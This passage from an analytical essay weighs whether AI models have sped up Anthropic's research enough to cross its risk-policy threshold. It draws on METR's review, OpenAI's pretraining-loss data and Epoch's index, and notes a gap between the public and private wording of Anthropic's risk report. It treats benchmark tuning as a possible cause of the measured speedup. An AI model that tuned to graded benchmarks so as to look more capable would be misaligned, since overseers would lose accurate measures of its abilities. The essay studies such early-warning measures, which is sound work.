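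**New training methods.** A single advance in training could have made everyone's research more productive without AI doing any of it. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, makes the strongest case for this. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company's pace was about constant before and after its acceleration. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same effect a year later.

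This would also help explain why the acceleration is smaller with all developers included. If Anthropic was catching up with methods that OpenAI already had, progress in the industry's best models would accelerate less than progress in Anthropic's own. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue, where growth across the leading companies has risen partly because fast-growing Anthropic has become a larger share of the total.

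METR partly agrees, since it thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is over why progress was still so fast a year later. A new training method would probably lead to a steady new slope, like OpenAI's after 2024. A loop in which better models do more of the research could keep making the slope steeper, although diminishing returns might cancel this out. In dprkay's version of the chart, the pace is still rising during 2026, which is only weak evidence for the loop because there are so few models and the error bars are so large.

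OpenAI has since published data that are harder to explain by training for reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, look at how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. They use the models as they were after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any training for reasoning. The models' prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

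A sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean that capabilities improve seven times as fast. nostalgebraist finds only one change in the trend of OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index, in 2024, so either the recent improvement in prediction hasn't shown up in benchmark scores yet or it matters less than it seems to. Larger pretraining runs or training data with more code like OpenAI's could also have caused the drop. Still, pretraining began improving much faster at a second company within months of Anthropic's acceleration, and a late start on reasoning models can't explain that.

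**Tuning to benchmarks** is one possible explanation for the acceleration. Companies train heavily on work that a computer can grade, and most of the benchmarks in AECI are Anthropic's own. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's acceleration also appears on Epoch's public index. But public benchmarks test much the same kind of work, which is why METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

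Naam's comparison with real work suggests the limit matters. Extrapolating from index scores gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and it grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If Anthropic's internal work is similar, a doubling on AECI may correspond to a much smaller acceleration in what its models can do without help. But Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published the equivalent.

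Progress sped up whether or not AI was the cause. Davidson argues that if AI didn't supply the extra research effort, progress must have become easier for some other reason, such as better training methods, and a given amount of research now produces more progress than people thought. That would strengthen a future feedback loop once AI does take over the research. Davidson also thinks METR's result rules out the most extreme claims that compute limits research, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute.

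### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of that pace. In the public version of its risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

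Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". This seems right, because "less than two" is also accurate for 1.2, and a reader who saw only the public version could not tell which figure was meant. In its review of the report, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

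In late September, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, METR published its estimate of about 2. Cotra concluded from METR's report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

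Cotra's case is strongest on causation. METR's 80% is easily a substantial part of the doubling, and Tadepalli's 44% arguably is too. A doubling also counts if Anthropic only expects it, and since Anthropic may imminently meet its threshold, it is close to expecting one.

The case is weaker on the size of the acceleration. METR's main estimate of 1.9 compares the past year with the average over the previous 19 months, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the relevant figure falls to about 1.6. The figure could also be higher than 1.9, because AI was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025, and a baseline from before that might be slower.

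A rough conversion to effective compute supports Cotra's view. The later part of METR's trend rises by about 29 points a year. If 7 points correspond to a tripling of effective compute, as on Epoch's index, this rise equals slightly more than four triplings a year, or more than 81-fold growth. In the example in Anthropic's policy, 81-fold annual growth counts as a doubling of the old rate. But the two indices have different scales, so the close match may be partly luck.

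These figures neither prove nor rule out that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning. If the error bars were proportionally as wide as METR's, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower bound passed 2. By then, the company would have been moving at more than twice its old pace for some time.
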